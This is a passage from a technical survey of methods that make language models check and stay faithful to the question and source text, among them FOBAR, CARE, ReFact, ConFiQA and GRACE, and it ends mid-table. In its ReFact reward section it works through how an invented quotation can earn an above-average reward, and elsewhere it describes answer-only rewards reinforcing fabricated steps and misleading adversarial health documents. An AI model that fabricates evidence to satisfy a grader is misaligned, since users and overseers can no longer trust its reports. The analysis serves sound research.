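Two related methods hide one number in the question and test whether the model can recover it from the proposed answer. Unlike RCoT, they choose among answers the model has already given and don't explain what went wrong.

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, have the model produce several candidate answers and rewrite each one as a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam". The method adds this statement to the problem, replaces one of the original numbers with X and has the model solve for X. It repeats this for each number and picks the candidate that lets the model recover the most numbers correctly. Testing only one number would be risky because that number might be irrelevant to the question. For example, if Dana works 9 hours on Friday and the question is about her weekend earnings,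 the model can't work out the 9 from any answer.

On GSM8K, Self-Verification raised the accuracy of code-davinci-002 from 60.8% to 65.1%. Self-consistency alone reached 78.0%, and adding Self-Verification raised that by only 0.3 points. Across all eight tests, the gain over self-consistency with this model was at most 0.4 points.

Forward-backward reasoning (FOBAR) skips the rewriting, which can introduce mistakes of its own. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, keep the question as it is apart from the masked number, and add a sentence giving the candidate answer and asking for x. They then combine the result with an ordinary vote:

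$$P(A) \propto \sqrt{P_F(A)\,P_B(A)}$$

Here $P_F$ is the candidate's share of the votes when the model solves the problem normally, and $P_B$ is the candidate's share of all successful recoveries of masked numbers.

In one FOBAR example, three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69, and the question asks for the smallest. The model answered 21 in 16 attempts and 23 in the other 24, so a majority vote would return 23. That is the middle number, which suggests that the model often answered a slightly different question. FOBAR then masked the 69 and had the model recover it from each answer. All ten attempts starting from 21 gave 21 + 23 + 25 = 69, while all ten starting from 23 gave 23 + 25 + 27 = 75, so FOBAR chose 21.

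### When a misreading passes the test

In that example, the model read "smallest" correctly when working backwards. Kylar's glasses show what happens if it doesn't. Suppose the model has applied the discount only to the 16th glass and answered $78, and the backward question hides the $5 price. If the model now reads the discount correctly, eight glasses cost the full price $p$ and eight cost $0.6p$:

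$$8p + 8(0.6p) = 12.8p = 78, \qquad p \approx 6.09$$

This doesn't match the $5 in the query, so the test counts against $78. But if the model again discounts only the last glass, it gets

$$15p + 0.6p = 15.6p = 78, \qquad p = 5$$

The wrong answer passes because it leads back to the correct hidden price. The correct answer, $64, would fail because 64 ÷ 15.6 gives a price of about $4.10, not the hidden one. A consistent misreading can therefore make the test favour the wrong answer.

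Masking is better suited to catching numbers the model ignored. If the model ignored the discount and answered $80, a backward question that hides the 60% makes the discount hard to ignore again, because the model must now solve for it. The result is 100% instead of 60%, which exposes the error. But neither "every second" nor "permanently infertile" in the rabbit puzzle contains a number to mask.

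Jiang and colleagues adapted FOBAR to words by having the model choose between the hidden word and an alternative. This version beat self-consistency by 0.5 to 1.2 points on questions about dates and on joining the last letters of words.

On GSM8K, FOBAR raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 81.9% with self-consistency to 85.1%, but raised GPT-4's only from 94.8% to 95.4%. It also needs many more calls. With eight backward attempts for each number and candidate, checking $64 and $78 against the three numbers in Kylar's problem takes 48 calls on top of those for the original answers. FOBAR can't help if every candidate is wrong, which was true of 211 of the 505 problems that GPT-3.5 with self-consistency got wrong across six tests. FOBAR reduced the total number of errors by 54.

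### Correcting answers without outside feedback

All these methods depend on intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without help from a person, a tool or the known solution. More recent evidence suggests that its success depends largely on how easy the answer is to check.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers. The largest gains were on SAT problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values can be hard to find but are simple to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. At most 2.1% of answers went from right to wrong.

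Results were much less consistent on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Haiku's accuracy on the multiple-choice part fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Revision corrected 12.75% of all its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, more than a third of the answers that had been right. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 39.0% to 42.75%. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote using the same number of calls, so some of the gains may come simply from trying again.

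Checking an answer against a question probably falls between these cases. It is easy to check whether "stacks of 8" appears in a short problem, but harder to check what the 150% refers to in Josh's house sale. RCoT works better with separate conditions than with whole problems, perhaps also because each comparison is smaller and easier.

Stronger models aren't necessarily better at correcting themselves. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models fix a larger share of their own errors, because stronger models make deeper mistakes. Stav and colleagues' results are mixed. Gemini 3 Pro fixed only 9% of its errors on the open-ended BBEH questions, compared with 14% to 24% for the other models, but it fixed all of its errors on SAT.

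*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of revision on longer texts. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, summarised 120 documents. Each model then received the document and its draft, with instructions to correct inaccuracies, omissions and unjustified statements. Human judges preferred human-written summaries to the models' for faithfulness 68% of the time before this revision and 64% afterwards.

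Liu and colleagues describe this as a reduction in faithfulness, but the percentages are win rates for the human summaries, so the drop means the models did slightly better. Having the models list the main claims and their supporting evidence before writing gave almost the same result, 65%. With so few documents, neither change is strong evidence of an improvement.

### Rereading without being asked

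Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refer back to the question without being told to, using phrases like "the problem states", but Zeng and colleagues argue that they are not guaranteed to do so.

Newer evidence supports the objection, at least for small models. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Echoes as Anchors* that three open reasoning models began by restating the question in 71% to 86% of their GSM8K solutions. These figures come from a classifier that examined only the first 32 words, so they don't count cases where a model reread the question later, as R1 did with Josh's house.

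One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was right 63.8% of the time when it restated the question and 57.2% when it didn't. The two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty, so this doesn't show that restating the question improved accuracy.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Hao and colleagues took wrong solutions that didn't restate the question, cut them off halfway and had the models continue. Inserting the words "now I need to look back at the question again:" before the continuation raised accuracy from 15.9% to 26.2% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.3% to 29.3% for Qwen3-8B. It made no difference for Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no reasoning training. Even with the inserted words, the two reasoning models got more than 70% of the answers wrong, so making rereading automatic, as Zeng and colleagues recommend, doesn't make it reliable.

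It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the question itself. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied over a million solutions from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Only about 6.3% contained a spontaneous change of strategy, and these changes seldom helped. But prompting a model to reconsider when it was uncertain, without mentioning the question, raised accuracy by 8.41 points on a 500-problem sample of MATH. Hao and colleagues' cut-off experiment didn't include a general prompt like this for comparison. In separate tests, though, their method of bringing the question back midway usually did better than inserting generic "thinking" words.

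Training can make models restate the question more regularly. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on GSM8K solutions that began by restating the question, and on nearly identical solutions with that opening removed. Accuracy was 94.2% with the restatement and 90.8% without it. For the DeepSeek model, however, accuracy under strict marking was lower with the restatement (78.2%) than without it (80.5%).

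A restatement can also pass on a mistake. In the DeepSeek model's correct solutions, the final layer gave 13.7% of its attention to the opening restatement, compared with 10.4% in wrong ones. Attention to the original question was nearly the same in both, at 5.8% and 5.5%. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* that correct final answers drew heavily on key parts of the earlier reasoning, including its statement of the problem's constraints. Neither result proves that attention caused the correct answers. But if models work mainly from their own version of the question, an error in that version could affect everything that follows unless they later return to the original.

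## CARE and ReFact: training a model to restate source facts as it reasons

Some researchers have trained models to quote the supplied text while they reason, so that rereading doesn't depend on a prompt or on chance. This matters most for long documents, where an answer may depend on two sentences among thousands. Overlooking one of those sentences is the same kind of error as ignoring Kylar's discount.

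### CARE

*Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARE, short for Context-Aware Retrieval-Enhanced reasoning. Here "retrieval" means finding passages in text the model already has, rather than fetching new text as in RAG.

The training examples come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Annotators had already marked the sentences that support each answer. Training has four steps:

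1. DeepSeek-R1 reasons through each question, and Wang and colleagues discard the attempts with wrong answers.
2. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, inserts the marked sentences into the reasoning word for word, usually just before the conclusions that depend on them. Tags then mark each quotation.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student model on the resulting 7,739 examples.
4. GRPO continues the training on two other sets of questions, beginning with short texts and gradually moving to longer ones. This step needs correct answers but no marked sentences.

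The second step inserts the quotations into reasoning that is already finished. If DeepSeek-R1 had answered from parametric knowledge (what it learned in training), the edited example would look as if the answer had come from the text. Training on these examples therefore teaches context faithfulness, but not necessarily process faithfulness.

The GRPO reward gives a weight of 0.7 to the answer, 0.1 to the format and 0.2 to retrieval. To earn the retrieval reward, a response must contain tagged quotations, and all of the quoted text must appear in the document. The quotations do not have to be relevant.

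Wang and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "River Thames", the answer "River Thames, London" scores 80 out of 100 because of the extra word. On four question sets from LongBench, a collection of tests on long texts, average F1 rose from 44.5 to 59.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.8 to 56.8 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Much of this gain may come simply from reasoning before answering. The original models averaged 6 to 25 tokens per question, while the CARE models averaged 560 to 942. Wang and colleagues did not test the original models with an instruction to reason step by step.

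Tests of the separate parts of the training support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.3 across five benchmarks before training and 48.8 after fine-tuning alone. Adding GRPO without the retrieval reward raised the average to 54.4, adding the reward raised it to 56.2, and gradually moving to longer texts raised it to 58.4. The retrieval reward thus added 1.8 of the roughly ten points gained, although the model had already learned to quote during fine-tuning.

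One published example shows how quoting can fail. The question asks how many citizens live in the city that contains Yau Ma Tei North. The model correctly identified the city as Hong Kong and quoted a 2021 population estimate of 7,413,070. It then quoted the district's population, 12,817, and considered whether the question was about that instead. Wang and colleagues counted its answer as wrong. The reference answer was 7.2 million, so even the Hong Kong figure would not have matched. The retrieval reward does not depend on whether a quotation answers the question, so both quotations would earn it if they appear in the text.

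### How ReFact builds its training examples

ReFact aims for fewer, more useful quotations. In *REFACT* (July 2026), Jin, Xiao and colleagues have a stronger model write the quotations as part of its reasoning. A quotation can be as short as a name or as long as part of a paragraph.

The stronger model, or teacher, is a version of Gemini 3.1. It receives a question from HotpotQA or MuSiQue (a similar dataset), the short passages needed to answer it, and the supporting facts that annotators marked. It is instructed to put a numbered quotation before every claim these facts can support, then state what the quotation shows.

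In one example, a ReFact model was asked which body of water is near George Mills's birthplace. It quoted a sentence that gives his birthplace as Deptford and continued, "which establishes that his birthplace is Deptford". It then quoted a sentence that places Deptford on the south bank of the River Thames and answered "River Thames".

Jin and colleagues keep a teacher's example only if its tags are in the right format, its answer is correct, every quotation comes from the marked facts, and GPT-4o can answer the question from the quotations alone.

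They then hide the original passages in unrelated novels or journal articles, making texts of 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. They fine-tune the student, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, to read the long text and write the reasoning that the teacher wrote from the short one, so the student has to find facts that the teacher received directly.

Finding the relevant facts in a novel is probably easier than finding them in many real documents, because the novel contains little that a model could mistake for evidence about George Mills's birthplace. A long contract may contain several similar clauses, only one of which applies.

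### The reward

After fine-tuning, GRPO has the student write four responses to each question and scores them with the same four criteria:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{traceability}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{answerability}}$$

Each term would be easy to satisfy without good reasoning if it were the only one:

- **Format** would permit correctly numbered tags around any text, followed by any answer.
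- **Accuracy** would permit a lucky guess, or an answer from memory with no use of the text.
- **Traceability** would permit true quotations that don't help answer the question.
- **Answerability** would permit an invented quotation that states the answer, or a copy of the whole passage.

Together the terms rule out most of these, but not all, because of how they are weighted. Suppose each term scores either 0 or 1 and the student writes the following four responses to the question about George Mills. The last column shows each response's reward minus the group's average, 0.775.

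| Answer | Quotations | Criterion failed | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Thames | Both supporting facts | None | 1.0 | +0.225 |
| River Thames | An invented sentence that Mills was born beside the Thames | Traceability | 0.9 | +0.125 |
| River Thames | Only the date of Mills's death | Answerability | 0.7 | −0.075 |
| Deptford Creek | Both supporting facts | Accuracy | 0.5 | −0.275 |

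The invented quotation has an above-average reward, so GRPO would reinforce it. Fine-tuning on real quotations should make such inventions less common, but the reward only weakly discourages them.

The answerability check also depends on GPT-4o using only the quoted facts. Its training data probably included the fact that Deptford is on the Thames, so it could answer correctly from a quotation that gives only Mills's birthplace. The prompt Jin and colleagues print for this check is identical to the student's prompt and doesn't limit GPT-4o to the quoted facts. This may be a printing error, so the actual instruction is unclear.

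### Results on long texts

Jin and colleagues compared ReFact with CARE and with the original Qwen3 models, which already reason at length. The table shows the results on five question sets from the first version of LongBench, along with the average number of tokens and restated facts in each response's reasoning.

| | Qwen3-4B: F1 | Tokens | Facts | Qwen3-8B: F1 | Tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
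| Original model | 53.0 | 969 | 25 | 56.0 | 1,177 | 22 |
| CARE | 52.3 | 1,641 | 32 | 56.2 | 1,204 | 25 |
| ReFact | 55.3 | 401 | 9 | 58.4 | 677 | 7 |

ReFact raised F1 by a little over two points for each model, with much shorter reasoning and far fewer restated facts. The gain for Qwen3-8B may be slightly smaller than it looks, because the original model's five scores in the main results average 56.4 rather than the reported 56.0. Its MuSiQue score is 49.7 in those results but 47.6 in a later table.

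CARE made almost no difference to these models. This supports the view that its large gains in the earlier study came mainly from teaching models to reason before answering, which Qwen3 already does.

ReFact's quotations also matched the marked evidence better than CARE's. The difference was small for Qwen3-4B (45.2 against 44.0 on another F1 measure) and larger for Qwen3-8B (51.0 against 45.1).

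On LV-Eval, which uses texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, ReFact raised average F1 from 37.7 to 41.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 44.4 to 49.1 for Qwen3-8B. But on the second version of LongBench, a harder multiple-choice test, accuracy fell slightly, from 27.7% to 27.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 35.9% to 35.4% for Qwen3-8B. The reasoning was again much shorter, so ReFact shortens reasoning more reliably than it improves answers.

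Shorter reasoning can keep a model from abandoning a good answer. On the question about George Mills, the original model found both supporting facts but kept considering other waterways and eventually answered "Deptford Creek". This is not a very clear error, though, because Deptford Creek is also a body of water in Deptford.

The reasoning is probably short mostly because the model imitates concise examples. LongFaith, an earlier method that also trains on reasoning with citations, reduced Qwen3-4B's reasoning to 441 tokens but lowered its F1 to 51.2.

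Jin and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate the quality of the reasoning, and ReFact scored highest. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because they instructed GPT-5.4 to score a short chain with all the necessary steps above a longer one with irrelevant or repeated content. ReFact's score therefore partly reflects its brevity, which was already known.

### What each part of the training adds

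Jin and colleagues tested several partial versions on the same five question sets to separate the effects of the training steps. The models in the last three rows all start from the model fine-tuned on the teacher's reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning | 54.1 | 57.0 |
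| GRPO with format and accuracy | 54.8 | 57.5 |
| GRPO with format, accuracy and traceability | 54.4 | 56.5 |
| GRPO with all four terms | 55.3 | 58.4 |

Fine-tuning on answers alone barely helped, so the gain didn't come just from learning how the reference answers are worded. Imitating the teacher's reasoning accounted for nearly half of the total gain. The two quotation terms together added 0.5 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger one.

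Adding traceability without answerability lowered the average for both models, possibly because a model can avoid traceability penalties by quoting less or by quoting only obviously safe sentences. Adding answerability as well raised the average above its level with neither term, perhaps because answerability makes the model quote enough to support the answer.

The pattern was less consistent on LV-Eval. Traceability alone raised Qwen3-4B's score there from 39.8 to 40.9 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 48.1 to 47.3. The full reward scored highest for both models on both tests. Jin and colleagues did not test answerability without traceability, so it is unclear whether the full reward needs both. Most of these differences are around one point, so another training run might change some of them.

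Numbering the tags also seems to help. When Jin and colleagues removed the numbers from the fine-tuning examples, Qwen3-4B's average score fell from 54.1 to 52.9 and the model wrote about 50% more quotations. The numbers may help the model keep track of what it has already quoted.

### The need for marked evidence

ReFact needs marked supporting facts both for the teacher to write examples and for scoring traceability during GRPO. HotpotQA and MuSiQue include them, but a company training a model on its own contracts would have to pay people to mark the relevant clauses. It would also need a strong teacher and another model to check answerability. CARE needs marked facts only for fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues' fine-tuning on highlighted answers also relied on specially formatted examples.

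The set of marked facts can also be incomplete. If a document states Mills's birthplace in two sentences and the annotators marked only one of them, a model that quotes the other loses the traceability reward despite having read the text correctly.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, avoid this requirement by having a model judge the evidence. The model being trained quotes its evidence before reasoning, and a reward model compares the quotations from all the responses to a question and scores each from 1 to 5. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model averaged 58.0% accuracy on eight tests before this training, 59.2% after GRPO that rewarded only format and answers, and 63.1% with the evidence reward.

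That result used a weight of 0.3 for evidence and 0.6 for the answer. When Guan and colleagues raised the evidence weight to 0.5 and lowered the answer weight correspondingly, accuracy fell back to 59.2%. Too much weight on evidence can evidently train a model to find good quotations at the expense of using them.

Their main argument for rewarding evidence is that rewarding answers alone also reinforces lucky guesses, but such guesses seem to have been fairly rare. Human annotators examined 100 questions that both trained models had answered correctly. They found that the quoted evidence fully supported the answer 92.6% of the time for the model trained without the evidence reward and 97.3% of the time for the model trained with it.

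Guan and colleagues also tested whether models struggle more with finding evidence or with reasoning from it. An untrained Qwen3 model scored 63.0% on MuSiQue when given evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro had selected from the text, compared with 45.0% in the main tests, where it had to find the evidence itself. Choosing the best of several lines of reasoning without improving the evidence made no difference. However, Gemini had the correct answers when it selected the evidence, so its selection may have revealed some of them.

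Two related methods use other kinds of reward. *LongR* (2026) uses no fine-tuning examples for long texts and rewards a model for consulting passages that provide useful information. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) gives separate rewards for adding useful evidence, dropping distractions and linking related facts. Other researchers score every reasoning step for faithfulness.

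### When the text contradicts what the model learned

It is hard to tell whether a model used a text that only repeats what the model already knows. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with ConFiQA, a benchmark whose passages contain false statements about well-known subjects.

To build the benchmark, Bi and colleagues collected facts about entities from the most visited Wikipedia pages. GPT-4 wrote passages that included these facts, and the researchers then replaced the key names with others of the same type. The benchmark has three parts with 6,000 questions each. Single-hop questions require one fact, which has been altered. Multi-hop questions require a chain of two to four facts, one of which has been directly altered. In the third part, multi-conflicts, every fact in the chain has been altered.

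In one example, the text describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. The answer according to the text is Komšić, but a model relying on memory would answer Charles III. A model that accepted Moore's American citizenship but ignored the change of president could answer Joe Biden, who was president when Bi and colleagues built the benchmark.

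Models often ignored the text. On single-hop questions, GPT-4o gave the answer from the text 12.1% of the time and the original fact 56.7% of the time. Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model, gave the answer from the text 61.5% of the time. Bi and colleagues suggest that more advanced models are more confident in what they have learned.

On single-hop questions, ReFact reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that followed memory from 20.8% to 13.1% and raised the share that followed the text from 63.9% to 69.2%. With CARE, the shares were 14.6% and 67.7%. But CARE's answers exactly matched the expected wording more often, at 67.4% compared with 65.6% for ReFact and 48.4% for the original model.

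The exact-match figures are hard to interpret. By Bi and colleagues' definitions, an answer that exactly matches the text's answer also counts as following the text, so the share of exact matches can't exceed the share of answers following the text. But on the multi-hop questions, Jin and colleagues report 64.2% exact matches for ReFact and 62.4% of answers following the text, so they must have calculated at least one of these figures differently. The fall in answers from memory is more convincing, because it appears in all three parts and for both sizes of model.

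The results also suggest that learning to quote true statements carries over to false ones, as neither ReFact nor CARE needs altered texts for training. Bi and colleagues' own method, which does need them, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make answers based on the altered text more likely than answers based on the original facts. This raised the share of Llama-3-8B's single-hop answers that followed the text from 35.8% to 69.7%. Fine-tuning on just the answers that followed the text raised it to only 36.9%.

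The conflict between text and memory may matter less in other tasks. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested models on turning structured data into prose in four languages. With Kimi K3 as the judge, false data lowered faithfulness scores by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. Kochelka and colleagues also found that a poorly chosen judge would have exaggerated the effect. Describing data calls for less recall than answering a question does, which may explain part of the difference from ConFiQA.

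### Whether to follow a false text

A high score on ConFiQA means that a model repeats false statements, which is not always desirable. In a word problem, the user decides the facts. If the user writes that the rabbits are infertile or that a glass costs $5, the model's knowledge of real rabbits or glasses is irrelevant. The same usually applies when a user asks what a contract or novel says. But someone who asks a factual question and supplies an unreliable web page probably wants the truth.

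Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, argue that a model should weigh the text against its own knowledge, an ability they call situated faithfulness. They measure it as the average of two accuracies:

$$SF = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{true}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{false}}}{2}$$

The first score is the model's accuracy when the text supports the correct answer, and the second is its accuracy when the text supports a wrong one. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions. If it always follows the text, it scores 100% and 0%, for an average of 50%. If it always ignores the text, it scores 60% in both cases. An ideal model would follow every true text and reject false ones when it knew the answer, scoring 100% and 60%, for an average of 80%. But ConFiQA would score the model that always follows the text above the ideal one.

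Huang and colleagues found that models, including GPT-4o, relied too much on the supplied text, while Bi and colleagues found that GPT-4o relied on it too little. The choice of texts probably explains much of the difference. Bi and colleagues used ConFiQA, which contradicts famous facts, sometimes absurdly. Huang and colleagues' texts contained more plausible errors, including real mistakes from Reddit posts. Warning GPT-4o that the text might be wrong and asking it to judge for itself raised its score by up to 24.2 points.

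More recent models can also follow false information too readily. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several worked examples of a false scientific or historical rule, with hints that it was only a personal theory or an unsupported revision. They then asked a question about the real world. Among answers that matched either the real rule or the false one, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the real rule 55.1% of the time, and five other recent models did so between 13.6% and 44.8% of the time. Some of these errors are understandable, since people usually include examples for a model to follow.

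Training models to follow examples more closely made this worse, and the share of answers that followed the real rule fell by up to 15 points. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training on both cases where the examples' rule applied and cases where it didn't. This raised accuracy on the real-world questions by an average of 9.2 points across four models and also made the models better at following valid examples. CARE and ReFact don't similarly train models to recognize when to reject a source.

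The risk is most serious in areas such as health. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models on health questions with a single document in the prompt. Correct answers were more common with helpful documents and less common with harmful ones. When the document was written to mislead the model, often almost none of its answers were correct. Training a model only to quote its source would not teach it to reject such a document, and accurate quotations might make its answer look more reliable.

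The best response to a conflict is often to report what the text says and point out that it seems wrong. ConFiQA gives no credit for this, because Bi and colleagues count an answer as following the text only if it doesn't also mention the original fact or deny the false one.

### Restarting from the question and a summary

Long reasoning creates a similar problem to long documents, because the model's own writing gradually fills the context. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, November 2026) presents a method that periodically replaces this writing with a summary.

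The model solving the problem, called the solver, reasons in stretches of about 4,000 tokens. A second model summarises each stretch in at most 512 tokens. The solver then continues from the original question, the summaries it has kept and the last 128 tokens of its reasoning. Unlike a solver that works from a Sticker alone, it always has the user's exact wording.

Cao and Xie train only the summariser, and they need neither correct answers nor a stronger teacher. They first record several ways in which the solver continues from its full reasoning. For each token of those continuations, they calculate how much the summary changes its probability:

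$$\Delta = \log P(\text{token} \mid \text{question, summary, last 128 tokens}) - \log P(\text{token} \mid \text{question, full reasoning})$$

A negative value means the summary has lost information the solver was using. GRPO rewards summaries that keep these losses small. Copying the most recent text is often enough to predict the next few words, so the reward gives more weight to tokens that such a copy predicts badly.

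One test shows why restarting helps. A small solver received 64 unrelated multiplication problems in one prompt. Without summaries, it solved 46.9% of them overall, but less than 5% of the last ones. With an untrained summariser it solved 72.9%, and with a trained one 82.2%. Keeping only the last 256 tokens gave 74.0%, so most of the improvement came from shortening the context.

With a limit of 32,000 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 solver scored 53.4% on 90 problems from AIME 2024 to 2026 without summaries, 59.6% with an untrained summariser and 61.1% with a trained one. Training the summariser helped more on Futoshiki, a number puzzle. The untrained summariser lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 34.2%, while the trained one raised it slightly to 46.1%.

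With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the same solver scored ten points higher on AIME with summaries from the trained summariser than with none. Across all the mathematics problems, though, the trained summariser no longer had any advantage over the untrained one. Cao and Xie suggest that a solver with more tokens can rederive what a poor summary omitted.

The summaries are still far from complete. On mathematics problems, they retained 27% of the items in the solver's reasoning after training, up from 22% before. Training did more to prevent errors. The share of summary items that contradicted the reasoning or did not appear in it fell from 29.5% to 6.8%.

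Even an accurate summary could preserve a misreading. If the solver's reasoning already treats only Kylar's 16th glass as discounted, the reward favours a summary that leads it to continue that way. The original question is in the context, so the solver could notice the mistake, but nothing in the training encourages it to check. Cao and Xie did not test how often it checks.

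## Rewarding each reasoning step for staying with the source

ReFact's reward covers the quotations and the final answer, but not the sentences that connect them. If a model quotes a passage correctly, then misstates it but still reaches the right answer, the reward doesn't penalize the misstatement. Several methods from 2026 instead score each step or sentence of the reasoning.

### What an answer reward reinforces

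Standard GRPO gives each response one score and applies it to every token. Suppose a model is asked to name the body of water near George Mills's birthplace. It writes that Mills was born in Deptford, that he later moved to Greenwich, and that Deptford lies on the Thames. If the source text never mentions Greenwich, the model invented the second statement. But the final answer, "River Thames", is correct, so training makes all three statements more likely.

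Language models often give correct answers with flawed reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used o3-mini to check reasoning on MuSR, a set of multi-step problems. It found at least one flaw in 67.2% of the responses with correct answers. The flaws included logical gaps as well as misreadings, and some were minor.

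### How GRACE labels steps

For the GRACE benchmark, Pham and colleagues collected about 160,000 reasoning chains from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and eight open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Some questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and others come from logic exams. The researchers kept only the exam questions that a reader can answer from the passage alone.

Three judge models, two from the Qwen3.5 family and one from Gemma 4, labelled every step. The training set consists of chains on which they largely agreed. The test set consists of 437 chains, with 2,044 steps in total, chosen because the judges disagreed about them. Two pairs of trained annotators divided the test chains. Both members of each pair independently labelled every step in their share, and a fifth person settled their disagreements.

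Agreement within the pairs, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 on whether a step was faithful and 0.75 on the type of error. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If both annotators marked 40% of steps as unfaithful, they would agree on 52% by chance, so a kappa of 0.82 would mean that they agreed on about 91%. That is high, given that the judge models had disagreed on these chains. However, the annotation screen showed the correct answer, which may have swayed both annotators the same way.

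To find the error types, Pham and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B criticise steps in its own words, grouped more than 30,000 of these criticisms by similarity, and merged the groups into eight types. Repeating the process with Gemma 4 produced the same eight types.

| Questions | Error type | What is wrong with the step |
|---|---|---|
| Logic exams | Reversed reasoning | It turns a logical or causal relationship around |
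| Logic exams | Wrong argument reading | It mistakes what the passage argues |
| Logic exams | Rule violation | It ignores or breaks a stated condition |
| Logic exams | Overreaching claim | It goes further than the text, for example from "almost all" to "every" |
| Wikipedia | Groundedness violation | It adds a claim the text doesn't support |
| Wikipedia | Contradiction | It conflicts with an explicit statement |
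| Wikipedia | Confusion | It attaches a fact to the wrong person or thing |
| Wikipedia | Evidence neglect | It treats information in the text as missing |

A rule violation can be a clear case of factual drift. One passage rules out Canada and the UK as destinations for a man named Berto, but the model gave Canada as his destination.

In one example of contradiction, the text states that the French won the Battle of Borodino, although the Russian army withstood the attack. The model accurately quoted the words about the Russian army but used them as proof that the Russians had won. Checking that the quotation was genuine would not have caught this error.

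### Right answers after unfaithful steps

In the test set, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. Pham and colleagues selected chains that the judges disagreed about, which left out most of the chains that were easy to judge. The percentage therefore doesn't represent the rate in ordinary use.

An unfaithful step also isn't always harmful. One question asks for the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team, IF Brommapojkarna, has its headquarters. The model added that Bromma is a district of Stockholm and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. The annotators marked the claim about Bromma as unfaithful, even though it is true, because the passages don't include Bromma's location.

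The labels for this chain are debatable too. The annotators accepted as faithful a later step that repeats that the club is based in Stockholm. One passage also calls another club its "Stockholm rival", which arguably implies that the club is based there.

In another chain, the model first accepted that a man had committed fraud by selling a bicycle with faulty brakes. It then corrected itself, noting that the rule applies only to sellers who know about the defect, but the first step still counts as unfaithful.

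### How well models detect unfaithful steps

On the human-labelled steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 81.46, GPT-5.4 scored 78.53, and the open model Gemma 4 31B was close behind at 77.46. F1 penalizes both false alarms and missed errors. The scores of Gemma 4 31B and the Qwen3.5 models may understate their ability, because judges from these two families had disagreed about the test chains.

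The prompts for all these models described the error types. Without that description, Gemma's score fell to 68.8. Small models did much worse, but fine-tuning them on the GRACE training set helped a lot, raising Qwen3-8B's score from 49.56 to 71.21.

### Training with a step reward

Pham and colleagues then used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models on the same kinds of questions. Apart from a penalty for a badly formatted response, the reward was

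$$R = F_1(\text{answer}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

where $F_1$ measures word overlap with the correct answer, $K$ is the number of steps, and $s_k$ is 1 if a judge considers step $k$ faithful and 0 if not. The judge was a Qwen3-4B model fine-tuned on the GRACE training set. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models without the second term. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4, measured the faithfulness of the results.

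| Model and training | Exam F1 | Wikipedia F1 | Faithfulness (Qwen3.5) | Faithfulness (Gemma 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, none | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B, answer reward | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
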